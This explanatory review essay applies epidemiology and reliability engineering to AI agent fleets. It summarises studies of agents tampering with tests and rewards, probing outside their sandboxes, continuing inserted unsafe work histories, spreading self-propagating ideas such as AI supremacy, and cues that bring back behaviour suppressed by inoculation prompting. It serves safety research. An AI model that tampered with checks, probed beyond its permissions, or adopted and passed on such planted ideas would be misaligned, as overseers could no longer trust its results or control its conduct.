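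Jeong calls the weights a model's "Core" and its instructions, environment and hardware its "Shell", and treats behaviour as the product of both. *M-CARE* (2026) uses this scheme to sort case reports of AI misbehaviour by where the main cause lies. A fault in the Shell needs new instructions, while a fault in the Core may need retraining. However, Jeong describes the treatment framework as entirely theoretical.

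Philosophers also debate what counts as one AI self. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six candidates, including the weights, the running instance, the character and the whole system around the model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that stable personas can help distinguish individual minds. People investigating tampering do not have to settle that debate, because any grouping is useful if susceptibility differs between its members and someone can act on the difference.

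### Clinical and epidemiological studies of AI agents

Well before language-model agents were common, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, proposed treating harmful AI behaviour as psychological disorder. They expected advanced systems to be too complex for engineers to prove safe, and hoped the methods of psychopathology would be more practical.

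The same researchers then modeled addiction in the game of Snake, where a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018, *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*). They added a "drug" fruit to the usual food. Ordinary food gives a reward of r and lengthens the snake by one cell. The drug gives k × r and lengthens the snake by u cells, which makes the rest of the game harder. The agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each possible move, giving later rewards less weight.

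Behzadan and colleagues define addiction as the compulsive pursuit of short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total. In their formulation, an agent is addicted if it rates eating the drug above the alternative even though eating it leads to a worse position. They derived a condition that guarantees this. On an n × n board, with a snake of initial length L and a discount factor γ (the weight that each later step keeps relative to the one before), it is

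(k − 1) / γ > n² − L

The right-hand side is the most food the snake could still eat, so the drug's immediate reward must outweigh everything the agent might lose. The drug must also give less reward per cell of growth than ordinary food, so k must be smaller than u.

The experiment compared three settings, with agents trained 20 times in each. In the first, the drug gave no reward and no growth. The second used k = 1.5 and u = 4, and the third used k = 6 and u = 8. The agents in the first setting scored highest. Those in the other two ate slightly more drugs than food, though not significantly more, and settled into mediocre play.

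The experiment supports the theory less than the paper suggests. Behzadan and colleagues chose the third setting to satisfy both conditions, but with an 8 × 8 board, an initial length of 4 and γ = 0.9, the first condition requires k to be above 55. At k = 6, the left-hand side is about 5.6 and the right-hand side is 60. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so agents could still become addicted without meeting it. However, no experiment tested the condition. The size of the board may also partly explain the lower scores, because a snake that grows eight cells at a time soon runs out of room.

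The study shows that changing the rewards on offer changes the average behaviour of otherwise identical learners. The change in rewards is therefore what Rose calls a cause of incidence. The published results are averages over runs, so they don't show whether some agents were more susceptible than others. The agents also did not tamper with anything, because the game itself gave the reward for the drug.

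*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) comes closer to measuring susceptibility. In one of its seven simulated disorders, agents in a small grid world could collect a bonus repeatedly by standing on a drug tile. Prasad trained ten agents at each bonus size, varying only the random starting point. At the two smallest sizes, agents spent at most 2% of their time on the tile. Past a threshold they spent 50%, with a margin of error of 27 points, and at the largest size they spent 76%.

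A margin that wide across ten agents implies a standard deviation of roughly 40 points. At that dose, some agents must have spent most of their time on the tile and others hardly any, despite having the same training. Each agent had its own weights, so they count here as ten models rather than ten copies of one. Constitution can therefore differ between training runs that use the same recipe.

The psychiatric labels add little so far. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), no study that describes a language model's state in psychiatric terms has produced that state through what happened to the model. Researchers have instead given the model stories, instructions or a character to play. Acting anxious on request shows that a model can follow the request, but it is little evidence of how often the model would act that way unprompted.

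Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, avoid this problem by giving agents only the work and recording what they do. They ran a cohort study, which follows a defined group over time. They compare each agent to a person and its underlying model to that person's genes, and they measure an agent's age in completed tasks. Their main cohort had 200 agents running on nine models, and every agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks.

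The exposure was "curiosity", meaning an agent opened a file in its task folder that was marked as unnecessary in its instructions. The outcome was "probing", which covered looking outside the folder, inspecting the machine, trying blocked actions or using private information found there. Probing is not reward tampering, but an agent would have to do something similar to tamper with a scoring file outside its folder.

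Agents that had been curious earlier in a task had about twice the odds of probing later in it, after adjustment for model, task and progress through the task. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.08 to 3.55. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of probing cases. Agents were curious in 32% of their first six tasks and 19% of the rest, but the probing rate stayed at 17–19%, so waiting for them to gain experience would not have reduced it.

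Epidemiologists study smoking by observation because they cannot order people to smoke. Jiang and Colditz argue that curiosity in agents must be studied in a similar way, because an agent told to be curious shows only that it obeys. Experimenters can still control the opportunity for curiosity, and removing the unnecessary files for a random half of the agents would test the causal claim directly.

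Their totals also allow a rough version of the two-fleets test. Probing occurred in 641 of 3,600 tasks, or 18%. If every agent had had the same independent risk in each task, about 97% of them would have probed at least once, and the figure would be higher if some tasks were riskier than others. But only 72 of the 200 agents (36%) probed, and they did so in about nine of their 18 tasks on average, so probing was heavily concentrated in certain agents.

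The concentration might come from the models, if agents running on a few of the nine did most of the probing. It might also come from the agents' histories, because each agent kept a notebook from one task to the next. Jiang and Colditz did not rank the models, so the totals cannot separate these explanations.

A second cohort of 106 agents gives some idea of how much copies can differ. These agents gave a wrong or missing answer in 30% of tasks. At that rate, two answers picked at random would be one right and one wrong about 42% of the time. Two agents on the same model doing the same task differed in this way only 19% of the time, so model and task together explain roughly half of the variation, and history and chance explain the rest. For probing, breaking down the results by model and repeating the test with the notebooks cleared would show whether a developer should replace a model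 or reset its agents' memories.

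## The view that a fleet is one system with shared faults

A million agents running on one model share its weights, and often their instructions, tools and file servers. A fault in any of these can affect many agents on the same day. Epidemiologists can usually treat one patient's lung cancer as independent of the next patient's, but reliability engineers, who estimate how often machines and their parts fail, are slower to assume independence.

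### Common causes and the beta factor

A common-cause failure happens when one event or shared flaw makes many units fail together. If a factory keeps its main pump and its backup pump in the same basement, one flood stops both.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to include such events in a calculation. Suppose each unit fails with probability p in a given period, and a fraction β of that probability comes from causes that stop every unit at once. The probability that two units both fail is then approximately

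βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If each unit's failure probability p is 0.001 and there are no shared causes, both units fail together one time in a million. If β, the share of failures with a common cause, is 0.1, they fail together about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A third or fourth unit hardly helps, because adding units doesn't reduce failures from shared causes. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a NASA conference paper, reports that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. That figure describes engineered systems in general, so for AI agents it is only a starting assumption.

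Most agents in a fleet work on different tasks and do not back one another up. A shared trigger could still make many of them tamper at once, and it could also disable the agents an operator uses to check the others' work.

Suppose a developer runs one million agents, and each has a 0.001 probability of tampering on a given day. If they tamper independently, about 1,000 do so each day, give or take 32. Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's risk comes from a trigger that makes the whole fleet tamper. The trigger has a probability of 0.0001 a day, so it occurs about once in 27 years. On every other day about 900 agents tamper, and the long-run average is still 1,000.

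The assumption that every agent responds is extreme, since most of the copies Vaid tested alone did not cheat on the same faulty test. In a milder version, the trigger occurs once in 1,000 days and makes 10% of the fleet tamper. This trigger also accounts for a tenth of each agent's risk.

| | Independent agents | Shared trigger, 10% respond | Shared trigger, all respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cases a day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
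| Cases on an ordinary day | about 1,000 | about 900 | about 900 |
| Cases when the trigger occurs | – | about 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Time between triggers | – | about 2.7 years | about 27 years |
| Correlation between two agents | 0 | about 0.01 | about 0.1 |

A developer with the fleet in the last column has a 96% chance of seeing no trigger in a year and an 83% chance in five years. After a year without one, the records would cover 365 million agent-days and show a steady rate of 0.09%. They would provide almost no information about the trigger, because all the agents run during the same 365 days. At the usual 95% confidence level, a year without a trigger rules out only triggers that occur more often than about once every four months.

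### How many independent agents a fleet is worth

The correlations in the table can be turned into a measure of how much evidence a fleet provides. Let r be the correlation between whether one agent tampers on a given day and whether another does. If N agents each tamper with probability p, the variance of the fleet's daily rate is

[p(1 − p) / N] × [1 + (N − 1)r]

For independent agents r is zero and the second bracket equals one. A correlated fleet varies as much from day to day as a smaller group of independent agents would. The size of that smaller group is the effective sample size:

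N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

If the correlation between any two agents is 0.01, one million agents have an effective sample size of about 100. Ten million would too, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Yet a correlation of 0.01 is hard to notice in any pair of agents. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of tampering today and one does, the probability that a given other agent also tampers rises to about 1.1%.

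The same problem affects tests that repeat a few tasks many times. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked three models to read official web pages and extract the hazard statements for nine chemicals. They ran each model ten times on each chemical and obtained 267 usable results. Because these results all came from the same nine pages, the researchers put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. Similarly, if a developer tests 100 agents on each of five impossible tasks, the 500 results may mostly reflect the choice of tasks.

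Because the copies share weights, a developer who has found a trigger can test a few dozen of them to estimate how the rest of the fleet would respond to it. Finding the trigger is the difficult part, and testing more copies under familiar conditions does not help with that.

### Separately built systems also fail together

One remedy is to build the fleet from several different models. Software engineers have long used a similar method, called N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voting program takes the majority answer. The combined system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

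Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests.

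Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures were independent, we would expect two or more programs to fail together on about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programmers at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people into the same error. They also caution that the result comes from one application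 and does not make N-version programming useless, but it does mean that calculations that assume programs fail independently can overstate the method's reliability.

Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

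Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. If accuracy makes errors more alike, a developer who replaces several mediocre models with excellent ones may get fewer errors but also less diversity among them.

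Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

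Even knowing every pairwise correlation doesn't tell you how often all agents fail at once. Suppose agents A and B each tamper on half of all days, independently of each other. If agent C also tampers on half of all days, independently of both, all three tamper together on 12.5% of days. If C instead tampers exactly when A and B both tamper or both don't, all three tamper together on 25% of days. If C tampers exactly when only one of A and B does, all three never tamper together. In all three cases, the correlation between every pair of agents is zero.

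*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proved this point in general and measured its importance for 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The estimate is rough because there were only 17 such problems, but its 95% confidence interval (3.0% to 8.1%) excludes the prediction. A few mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, because the grader would mark every correct answer wrong on those problems. A faulty grader of that kind would also be a shared cause of tampering, since it would give every agent the same impossible task.

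### Whether mixing models helps

A vote among different models is often less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions on a Colombian law test correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer and outvoted those that were right.

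The vote in the chemical-hazard experiment had a similar result. The best of the three models made no errors in 90 runs, the middle one made seven in 87 and the weakest made 30 in 90. The vote made one error in 90. It therefore protected a user who might otherwise have picked the weakest model, but it did not clearly beat the best one. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that the program that combines the answers can also fail. If it failed on 5% of inputs, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model, however many agents took part.

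Tampering differs from answering exam questions, and operators may also want diversity because they care less about the average rate than about the largest number of agents that could tamper on one day. Suppose the developer in the worst example above divides the million agents equally among four models, each with its own independent trigger. A day on which 250,000 agents tamper together then comes about once in seven years. The average stays at 1,000 cases a day, but a day on which all million tamper becomes extremely unlikely.

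Mixing models has made large failures more frequent and the very largest ones rarer. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the harm grows with the number of cases. If each spoiled test result takes the same work to repair, the developer gains nothing on average. If 250,000 cases are manageable but a million would overwhelm the people who have to respond, the mixture is much safer.

The calculation assumes that the models do not share a trigger, and the measurements above give reason to doubt that. But those measurements are of wrong answers, and it is unclear how well they carry over to tampering. A model may answer wrongly because it lacks knowledge that other models also lack. Whether it edits a test depends more on how its developer trained it to behave, and developers may differ more in that training than in the text they collect. Researchers could measure the overlap in tampering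 directly by giving several models the same editable tests and recording which tasks each one tampered with.

Diversity probably matters most when one AI system checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own were marked correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own provider. A monitor that runs on the same weights as the agents it watches might similarly accept their justifications for tampering.

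Using a different model for the monitor removes only one of the things it shares with the agents. Jones also recommends separating subsystems and avoiding shared control, power and location. For a fleet, this would mean keeping the monitor's instructions, credentials and files separate from the agents'. A developer could also introduce each new model to part of the fleet first, so that any new fault affects only those agents.

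### Training as a common cause

A reward that a developer sets by mistake during training can affect every agent that later runs on the resulting weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which the company investigated its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

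ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a user-selected setting that added instructions to be playful, produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many as an ordinary one. The investigators found a deeper cause in the training, though an epidemiologist might have concluded from these figures that the Nerdy instructions were the main exposure. When the investigators compared outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style favoured those with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

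OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as training went on, goblins also became more common in responses without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from one condition to the other.

The habit then reached another model. Developers often reuse text written by one model as training examples for later stages or for the next model. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the investigators found the cause, and its training examples contained many goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had to add an instruction to suppress the habit when GPT-5.5 ran in its coding tool.

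If tampering passed from model to model in this way, replacing a faulty model with its successor would not remove the fault. Goblins are easy to search for, and users complained about them, but a tendency to edit tests is harder to spot in training data, particularly if the edited tests made the work look successful.

Developers have more serious reasons to worry about rewards that generalise. Researchers have found that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without being asked, can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as giving dangerous medical advice. They call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to prevent it: mixing the bad examples with many good ones, training the model on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

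Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable. A developer might tell the model that reward hacking is allowed on certain coding tasks. The developer hopes the model will learn to hack when told it may, without acquiring a general disposition to misbehave, and omits the instruction once the model is in use. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the method in the reinforcement learning of its production models, and researchers there found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment.

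All three methods worked in the standard tests, which ask simple questions such as how to make money quickly. The researchers then asked the same questions in a form that resembled the bad training examples. For models trained on insecure code, the cue could be as innocent as a request to format the answer as a piece of Python text. These are some of the rates of misaligned answers that they found:

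| Model and attempted fix | Standard questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good examples | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 10,000 good examples after the insecure code | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that the user requests for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

Training on good examples afterwards left the least of the behavior, but it was still about ten times as common with the cue as without it. The second and third rows of results also show that diluting bad examples with good ones can have very different effects depending on when the developer does it.

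The cues that undo inoculation can be hard to guess. In one experiment, the training examples taught a model to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a question used a certain format. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of responses to these questions. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back at a substantial rate. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from zero to 90%, depending on the training run.

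A developer who relied on the standard tests would see the average tampering rate fall sharply and might miss that the remaining risk now depends on a cue. In a fleet, this dependence can turn scattered cases into a common-cause failure. Suppose a model never tampers without the cue and tampers 20% of the time with it. If 1% of a million agents meet the cue in their separate tasks, 2,000 of them tamper. If an operator unknowingly writes the cue into the whole fleet's standing instructions, 200,000 agents tamper.

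The experiments are small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge, and they measure misaligned answers, not tampering. Most also trained models on another model's text. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own output, often with written reasoning, and both features reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, the exact inoculation prompt brought back misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's answers. Innocent and opposite prompts no longer had any visible effect. The researchers still see value in all three methods, provided developers do not treat a clean result on a standard test as proof that the behaviour has gone.

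Developers may be able to find dangerous cues before an operator uses one by accident. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt tends to bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when the internal state it produces in the model is closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. A developer could measure this similarity to screen a fleet's standing instructions, but the screening would not catch a cue that agents meet later in a file or on a website.

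### Shared surroundings

Agents can share a trigger that has nothing to do with their instructions. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers many agents working in the same environment, such as an AI company's main code repository or a popular website. If something there makes one agent misbehave, it could do the same to every other agent that reads it. The trigger might be a planted phrase, an accidental association from training or a persuasive idea.

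Anderson argues that agents can fail together without a lasting goal. A large group of agents could suddenly misbehave if their model behaves well almost everywhere but strongly pursues reward in one kind of situation, and they all enter that situation at once. Anderson's main target is a common argument from some developers that current models are safe because a large coordinated failure would require agents that secretly pursue the same bad goal in every situation, and current models show little sign of such goals. Anderson considers the situation-specific kind of failure less dangerous than deliberate coordination but thinks AI companies underestimate it, and recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families.

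The argument is stronger on whether such failures are possible than on how likely they are. Anderson's main evidence is the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents also influenced one another. Anderson notes that many details of the incident remain unclear. How strongly copies would fail together also depends on why they fail. A phrase that exploits a quirk of one model's training might affect no other model, whereas an impossible task with an editable test could lead agents on many models to edit the test.

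Driverless cars offer a comparison with a much longer public record. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into the same active construction closure on a California freeway on November 5, 2026. Six days later, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, after a separate incident in which a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including those outside California.

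None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. But an average over so many miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle one uncommon situation. When three cars make the same mistake at the same place, the most likely explanation is something they have in common, so a regulator has reason to expect a fourth car to make it too.

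Waymo had already paused its freeway service after similar incidents in May and made corrections before resuming it, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The company could keep its cars off freeways without stopping the whole fleet, which went on providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. An operator who finds a shared fault in a fleet of agents could similarly withdraw them from one kind of task until a correction has passed tests in that setting.

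The average also covered many versions of Waymo's software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. A fleet of agents has the same problem after an update, because most of its record may come from earlier weights.

Cars in a fleet can all fail at the same road closure without influencing one another. But agents in a shared repository can read the notes and code other agents leave there, so a cluster of tampering may come from a common trigger, from one agent's example or from both. Investigators can check what each agent had read before it tampered. If agents that had seen no trace of an earlier case tampered as often as those that had, a common trigger is the better explanation.

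## The view that tampering spreads between agents

An agent that has found a way to edit its tests may leave the edited file in a shared folder, record the trick in its notes or tell a teammate. If a second agent then copies the trick, the first case has caused the second, and the number of cases in a fleet depends partly on which agents read each other's work.

One agent's cheating can strongly influence another's. In Vaid's experiments, most agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. To predict how far a single case would spread through a large fleet, a developer would also need to know how many agents see each case and how soon someone stops it. Epidemiologists have a standard way of combining these quantities.

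### An epidemic model of agent sessions

Wu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, adapted an epidemic model to AI agents. They wanted to explain events such as the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Their model covers any unsafe behaviour that one session can pick up from another. Applied to tampering, it puts every session in one of four states:

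| State | Condition of the session | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | Has a clean context | Starts tampering unprompted, or reads about another agent's tampering |
| Exposed | Has read about tampering but not acted on it | Adopts the idea or rejects it |
| Infected | Tampers and can pass the idea on | Corrects itself, or the operator stops or resets it |
| Recovered | No longer tampers | May become susceptible again |

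Because these changes happen in a session's context, one model can have sessions in all four states at once. Recovery gives no lasting immunity.

An outbreak needs a seed, which is an agent that starts tampering without getting the idea from another agent. The chance of a seed grows with the number of opportunities to tamper, as it does for rare model outputs. If each opportunity has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a seed, the chance of at least one seed is 63% in 100,000 independent opportunities and above 99.99% in a million. Seeds are therefore likely in a large fleet, even if its agents very rarely tamper on their own.

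What happens after a seed depends on the reproduction number, R₀. This is the average number of further agents that one tampering agent leads to tamper, while nearly all the others are still susceptible. In a fleet of similar agents it is

R₀ = d × q

Here d is the number of other sessions that receive the idea while one session is tampering, and q is the probability that a session that receives the idea adopts it. If a tampering session reaches 1.5 others an hour and tampers for two hours on average before it recovers or someone stops it, d is 3.

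If 20% of those sessions adopt the idea, R₀ is 0.6. A seed then leads to 0.6 further cases on average, those lead to 0.36, and so on. The average total, including the seed, is

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

If 40% adopt it, R₀ is 1.2 and each generation of cases is on average 20% larger than the last. Growth continues until the fleet runs short of susceptible sessions or the operator intervenes. Most seeds would still die out, because the first few sessions may stop tampering before they influence anyone. If contact and recovery happen at constant random rates, a single seed has a 1 − 1/R₀ chance of starting sustained growth, or about 17%. With ten separate seeds, the chance that at least one does is 84%.

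Some agents may be immune because they reject the idea or never see it. If a share v of the fleet is immune, only 1 − v of the contacts can produce a new case, so the reproduction number falls to R₀(1 − v). Spread dies out once this is below one, which requires

v > 1 − 1/R₀

The table shows the results for three contacts per tampering session.

| Probability of adoption | R₀ | Average cases per seed | Immune share needed |
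|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | None |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.5 | None |
| 30% | 0.9 | 10 | None |
| 40% | 1.2 | Possible runaway spread | 17% |
| 80% | 2.4 | Possible runaway spread | 58% |

The immune agents have to be distributed across the fleet, because if they all work on one project, tampering can still spread among the other agents.

### Reducing seeds or reducing spread

As long as R₀ is below one and few agents are affected, the fleet's tampering rate is roughly

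fleet rate = seed rate / (1 − R₀)

Suppose agents working alone tamper in 0.1% of sessions (the seed rate). If R₀ is 0.9, the rate across the fleet is 1%. Halving the seed rate lowers the fleet rate to 0.5%, while halving the number of contacts between agents lowers R₀ to 0.45 and the fleet rate to about 0.18%. If R₀ were only 0.1, halving contacts would hardly help, because nearly all the cases would arise without contact.

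Above the threshold, reducing the number of seeds makes outbreaks rarer but not smaller. Wu and colleagues conclude that a developer has to address adoption, contact and recovery as well as seeds.

A fleet with several models needs separate measurements of how tampering spreads within each model and from each model to the others. Suppose a tampering agent on either of two models leads an average of 0.5 agents on its own model and 0.6 on the other to tamper. Tests within either model would show tampering dying out, but the R₀ of the whole fleet is 1.1, so it can spread. Mixing models to avoid a shared trigger therefore gives less protection if their agents read each other's files.

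Developers may not know which agents can reach each other. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of running public agent evaluations, which often process many supposedly separate tasks at once. One coding tool's default settings let one task's isolated environment read data from another's, while a different tool's defaults blocked this. In a third case, two attempts at a task had separate result files but shared a workspace, where one attempt could overwrite what the other had left. This could contaminate an evaluation even if no agent meant to tamper. The researchers supplied the network addresses and ran no AI models in these checks, so they found usable channels but did not test whether agents would find them.

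### How readily agents adopt unsafe work

To measure adoption, the same team wrote 20 simulated workplace tasks, such as processing a refund, releasing software or handling medical data. Each task offered a safe action and a prohibited one. A Qwen model with weakened safeguards produced unsafe work histories that stopped just before the prohibited action. The researchers then presented each history to another model as that model's own earlier work and told it to continue. For comparison, they gave each model a legitimate version of the task and a version in which the user openly asked for the prohibited action.

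These are the shares of tasks in which each model carried out the prohibited action:

| Model | Legitimate task | Open request | Inserted unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that rarely causes harm in ordinary work can still be quite likely to continue harm that seems to be already under way. Resistance to open requests for harm was only a partial guide to whether a model would continue it. GLM-5.3 did no harm in 80% of the tasks when openly asked to cause harm, but in only 45% when given an unsafe history.

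Most of the tasks did not involve tampering. The closest concerned the integrity of an evaluation with private benchmark results. In that task, Qwen and DeepSeek took the prohibited action after the inserted history but not when the user asked for it. Each condition had only one run, so this result is suggestive at most.

Wu and colleagues say that their test does not measure how often seeds arise. Even if all 20 tasks were equally risky, a true rate of almost 14% could still produce 20 runs without harm. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without harm. The test did not measure onward spread, because it stopped after one handover. It did not measure recovery either, because the runs without harm include refusals, failed attempts and sessions that ran out of time.

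It would be a mistake to put the 40–95% figures into the formula for R₀, because an agent that inherits a whole history as its own work is under much more pressure than one that reads a colleague's note. With three contacts, the figures would give values from 1.2 to almost 2.9. Shorter histories had far less effect. When the researchers cut the histories to between a quarter and three-quarters of their length, GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 5–20% of runs, and only if the remaining part contained a complete proposed action. DeepSeek caused no harm, but it mostly stalled and never finished the task safely. These results support the team's advice that an agent taking over half-finished work should recheck that it has permission for the next step.

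### How far ideas travel

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas and goals that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. The researchers first had six agents work on a shared coding project, where one agent tried to spread an ideology to the rest. Some of the ideologies were fairly harmless, such as a devotion to whales, while others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans.

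Whale devotion spread on both models with reported results, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. AI supremacy, which was tested on more models, spread on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Adoption was much lower when the first agent could reach the team only through a single intermediary.

In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and exchanged messages. The researchers then wiped the newcomer's conversation but kept its files, and introduced the newcomer to another agent. Each idea was an instruction to perform an action, and some of the actions could have damaged a computer. The results depended on where an agent had stored the idea.

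| Agent carrying the idea | New agent adopts it | Carrier does not pass it on | New agent does not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carrier | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later carrier, idea in its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later carrier, idea in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The last group spread the idea poorly, mainly because its agents seldom mentioned it. When a carrier tried to pass it on, the new agent adopted it 62%, 71% and about 53% of the time in the three groups, respectively. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions could therefore reduce spread considerably, even if they remained just as easy to persuade.

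Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an idea adopted with probability p tends to spread if each carrier meets more than 1/p others, the same condition as R₀ > 1. About 88% of carriers had the idea in their instructions, so the average rate for later carriers was about 50%. At that rate, the threshold would be roughly two meetings per carrier.

These rates come from wordings that the researchers selected because they spread well, mostly on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, rejecting the idea and warning the other agent even when it was the first carrier. But greater capability did not guarantee resistance, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these action instructions as the smaller Haiku. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and no harmful ideology spread on Haiku.

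A short warning did more to stop the spread than any other change. The researchers added a paragraph to the agents' instructions that described self-spreading ideas and told the agents not to comply with them, and the spread stopped. They then tried more than 150 new wordings against warned Haiku agents, and none got past the first new agent. Some warned agents also persuaded the carrier to delete the idea, so the warning increased recovery as well as reducing adoption.

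The researchers also looked for spread outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing a spam campaign, they had about 700,000 posts, of which some 2,000 seemed intended to spread an idea from agent to agent. In the clearest case, seven accounts kept posting an invitation to a particular forum, and a few other agents followed it. The activity ended soon after the seven stopped. Despite many such attempts on the network, the researchers found no convincing chain of agents influencing one another.

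A deliberate attacker may cause wider spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied content planted in shared documents and found that it spread to 60–80% of the agents in larger simulations, through chains of up to eight steps.

### When the effect fades or follows the majority

The formula for R₀ assumes that every case is equally infectious. That assumption fits a trick that agents copy exactly, but other influences weaken as they pass from agent to agent. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the first of six agents in a chain a hidden bias towards a particular animal, though none of the messages named the animal. In one example, the first agent chose lions 427 times as often as usual on average, and the sixth only 3.1 times as often.

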